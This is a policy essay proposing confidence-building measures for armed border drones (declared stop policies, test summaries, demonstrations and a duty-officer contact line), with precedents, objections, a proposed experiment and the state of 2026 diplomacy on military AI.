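Each part of the following plan has a precedent, but no government appears to have tried them together. Two neighbours would start with one kind of weapon, such as armed drones that fly within 100 kilometres of their border.

1. Each side declares its stop policy. It says whether a stop order turns the drone away or shuts it down, which officers may give the order, and the longest time a drone can stay armed after losing contact.

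2. Each side sends a two-page summary of how it tests stop orders. The summary gives the main figures from its test reports and leaves out anything that would help the other side to build a jammer.

3. Once a year, each side invites the other to a demonstration, with drones drawn at random, some stop orders timed by the visitors and at least one flight with the link cut.

4. Duty officers keep a contact line open day and night. If a drone ignores a stop order or drops out of contact near the border, its owner reports the drone's position, its heading and the time by which it should disarm, and says that the neighbour may shoot it down.

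In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states ask who could confirm a confidence-building measure, what they would need to see, and when and how they would see it. The annual demonstration does best on this test, and the stop policy does worst because the neighbour can confirm its time limit only at that demonstration or when a drone goes astray.

The parts serve different people. Legislators would get most from the policy and the test summary, which they could read out in a hearing and compare with what the ministry has told them in secret. Allies may already have better test data than the summary contains, but an annual demonstration would let their officers practice with the weapon and measure how long an order from their own headquarters takes. The contact line matters most to the adversary because it is the only part that operates while a drone is in the air.

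On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. India acknowledged the launch two days later. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately, whether the missile had a self-destruct device and, if so, why the device hadn't worked. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but that agreement covered neither cruise missiles nor accidental launches.

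Pakistan stayed calm, but a government that expects an attack might not wait two days for an explanation. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour and loses contact 20 kilometres from the border can cross it in ten minutes. If the duty officer needs 25 minutes to get permission from the ministry, the warning will arrive at least 15 minutes after the drone. Both governments would have to authorise their duty officers in advance to send the warning, and give them a form with blanks for the position and heading so that nobody has to draft a diplomatic statement first.

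Permission to shoot the drone down also makes the message more believable. An attacker could pretend that a drone had malfunctioned, but if he gave its true position, the neighbour could probably shoot it down and stop the attack. An owner who has really lost control gives up much less, since the drone is of no use to him and may start a war. The message could still be a trick to distract the neighbour's air defences from a second attack, so the neighbour could not safely rely on it completely.

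### Objections

Critics can fairly object that much of this reassurance is easy to fake. Any government can write a stop policy, and a test summary is not much harder to invent. Those two documents alone should hardly change a rival's mind. They become useful when the state also has to act on them, because a false claim about the time limit may then be exposed at a demonstration where visitors draw the drones by lot, or when a drone ends up on the wrong side of the border. Two neighbours who can manage only one part should therefore choose the contact line, even though the policy would be easier to announce.

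A more worrying possibility is that people will trust the switch more than they should. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but he believed the cruiser's identification system was better than his own judgement and didn't share his conclusion. A neighbouring state that has watched twenty drones stop on command might similarly fail to use its air defences when another crosses the border.

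The hosts can best guard against overconfidence by publishing their failures along with their successes, and by saying at the demonstration how little twenty clean stops prove. Including the contact line also helps, because a state that sets up a procedure for drones that don't stop is admitting that some won't. Ministers will still tell the press that the drones "can be switched off", and some listeners will believe it without the qualifications.

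Campaigners for a treaty also worry that an off switch could make autonomous weapons look respectable and help states field more of them. Puscas notes that many states in the Geneva talks have insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding rules. The campaigners' concern is reasonable, because a defence ministry that wanted a larger budget would find it useful to argue that it had shown it could recall its weapons.

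Britain argued in those talks in 2023 that a treaty would still need such measures to put it into practice. This seems right for off switches. If a future treaty banned weapons that nobody can recall, its members would need a way to show that their own weapons can be recalled, and it would help to have tried one beforehand. States could reduce the risk of giving cover by stating in the arrangement that it implies no approval of the weapons. They could also limit how many drones each side flies near the border. If the neighbour fears a deliberate attack, that limit would reassure it more than the switch would.

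Military officers are more likely to object that their side will disclose a lot and the rival very little. An open country already reveals more through its parliament and press, and Horowitz and Scharre add that democracies tend to comply more with the agreements they sign. A weaker country may instead fear that visitors will discover how few working drones it has. The usual answer is to disclose in steps. Both sides hand over their stop policies on the same day, and neither sends a test summary until both policies have arrived. If the rival then stops cooperating, the other side has given away only one document, most of which it could have published anyway.

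Reciprocity matters less for the contact line. If a state's drone is heading for a rival's radar station, the state gains by warning the rival, even if the rival has never warned it of anything, because the warning may prevent a war between them.

Finally, the four steps don't prove that anyone would use the switch in war. Horowitz and Scharre cite the old rules on capturing merchant ships, which governed how warships could stop them and required care for their crews. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, so their commanders abandoned the rules. A commander whose drones are winning a battle may have a similar reason to ignore an order to stop them.

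During the fighting, a rival should assume that the state will use its off switch only when doing so serves the state's own interests. Demonstrating the switch is meant to help in the weeks before a war, when both governments may still want to avoid one, and in the hours after a ceasefire, when leaders on both sides have a strong interest in calling their weapons back.

### Evidence on whether it changes a rival's mind

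No published survey, experiment or war game appears to have tested whether showing an off switch changes how threatening a rival seems. The scores from the UNIDIR workshop are no substitute, because they record what diplomats expected various measures to achieve, and those measures didn't include stop mechanisms. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated nuclear threats didn't test this either.

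The closest useful result may be from Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Players in his war games responded less aggressively when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. This makes it more plausible that a government would let its neighbour destroy a stray drone without retaliating, but it doesn't show that the neighbour would believe the warning.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether showing the off switch builds confidence. They could ask people to imagine that a drone from a hostile country has destroyed a radar station, and divide them at random into four groups. One group would learn nothing more. The second would read that the country had declared a stop policy, the third that it had also demonstrated the switch to foreign officers, and the fourth that it had done both and sent a warning before the strike. Everyone would then say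 how likely it was that the strike was an accident and whether to retaliate.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who would retaliate in the two groups being compared, and 7.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a warning lowered the share from 50% to 35%, the researchers would need about 170 people per group, or 680 in all. Recruiting that many is easy among the public but very hard among serving officers, whose reactions matter more. The 117 members of parliament whom Schwartz and Horowitz recruited would be too few to fill even one group.

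Such an experiment would also leave out the history between the two countries. An Estonian officer reading about Russia would start with a different level of suspicion than a Canadian reading about an invented state. War games with officers from both sides of a real border would be more convincing, and Shoker and colleagues recommend unofficial table-top exercises between competitors for similar reasons. Until somebody runs such a study, the case for the measure rests on the naval and European precedents and on general reasoning about signals. This is enough to justify a trial but not to predict how well the measure would work.

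### Who would agree to it in 2026

Governments have become less willing to sign even general statements about military AI. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration of 20 principles, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. Romansky gives 57 signatories for the first summit's document in 2023 and 64 for the second's in 2024, so the number of signatories fell by almost half between the second and third summits.

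According to Reuters, the principles included clear chains of command, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight where national security allows. A summary of stop tests would fit under those headings. Most of the signatories are friendly with one another and need little reassurance, but they could agree on a common format for the summary and try it out among themselves. If a rival ever wanted to join, it would then have fewer details to argue about.

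The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts have a similar aim to the contact line, and companies that get used to sending them may help governments work out what counts as an incident. But the United States and China did not join this agreement either, and alerts between friendly signatories do not help a country that sees a hostile drone approaching.

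A UN General Assembly committee passed its first resolution on military AI in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. Russia has spoken well of confidence-building measures in the Geneva talks, but its neighbours will remember how it treated the Vienna Document.

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither country wanted to give that decision to a machine. The agreement involved no exchange of evidence. As of early December 2026, the two governments did not appear to have published any agreement about showing each other that their military AI can be stopped.

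The United States and China may not need a new forum to begin. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, recommended confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020 and cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. American and Chinese officers already hold regular talks about safety at sea under their 1998 agreement. The talks resumed in April 2024 after a gap of more than two years. The officers could use them to settle what a warning about an unresponsive drone should contain and who would answer the call, without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.
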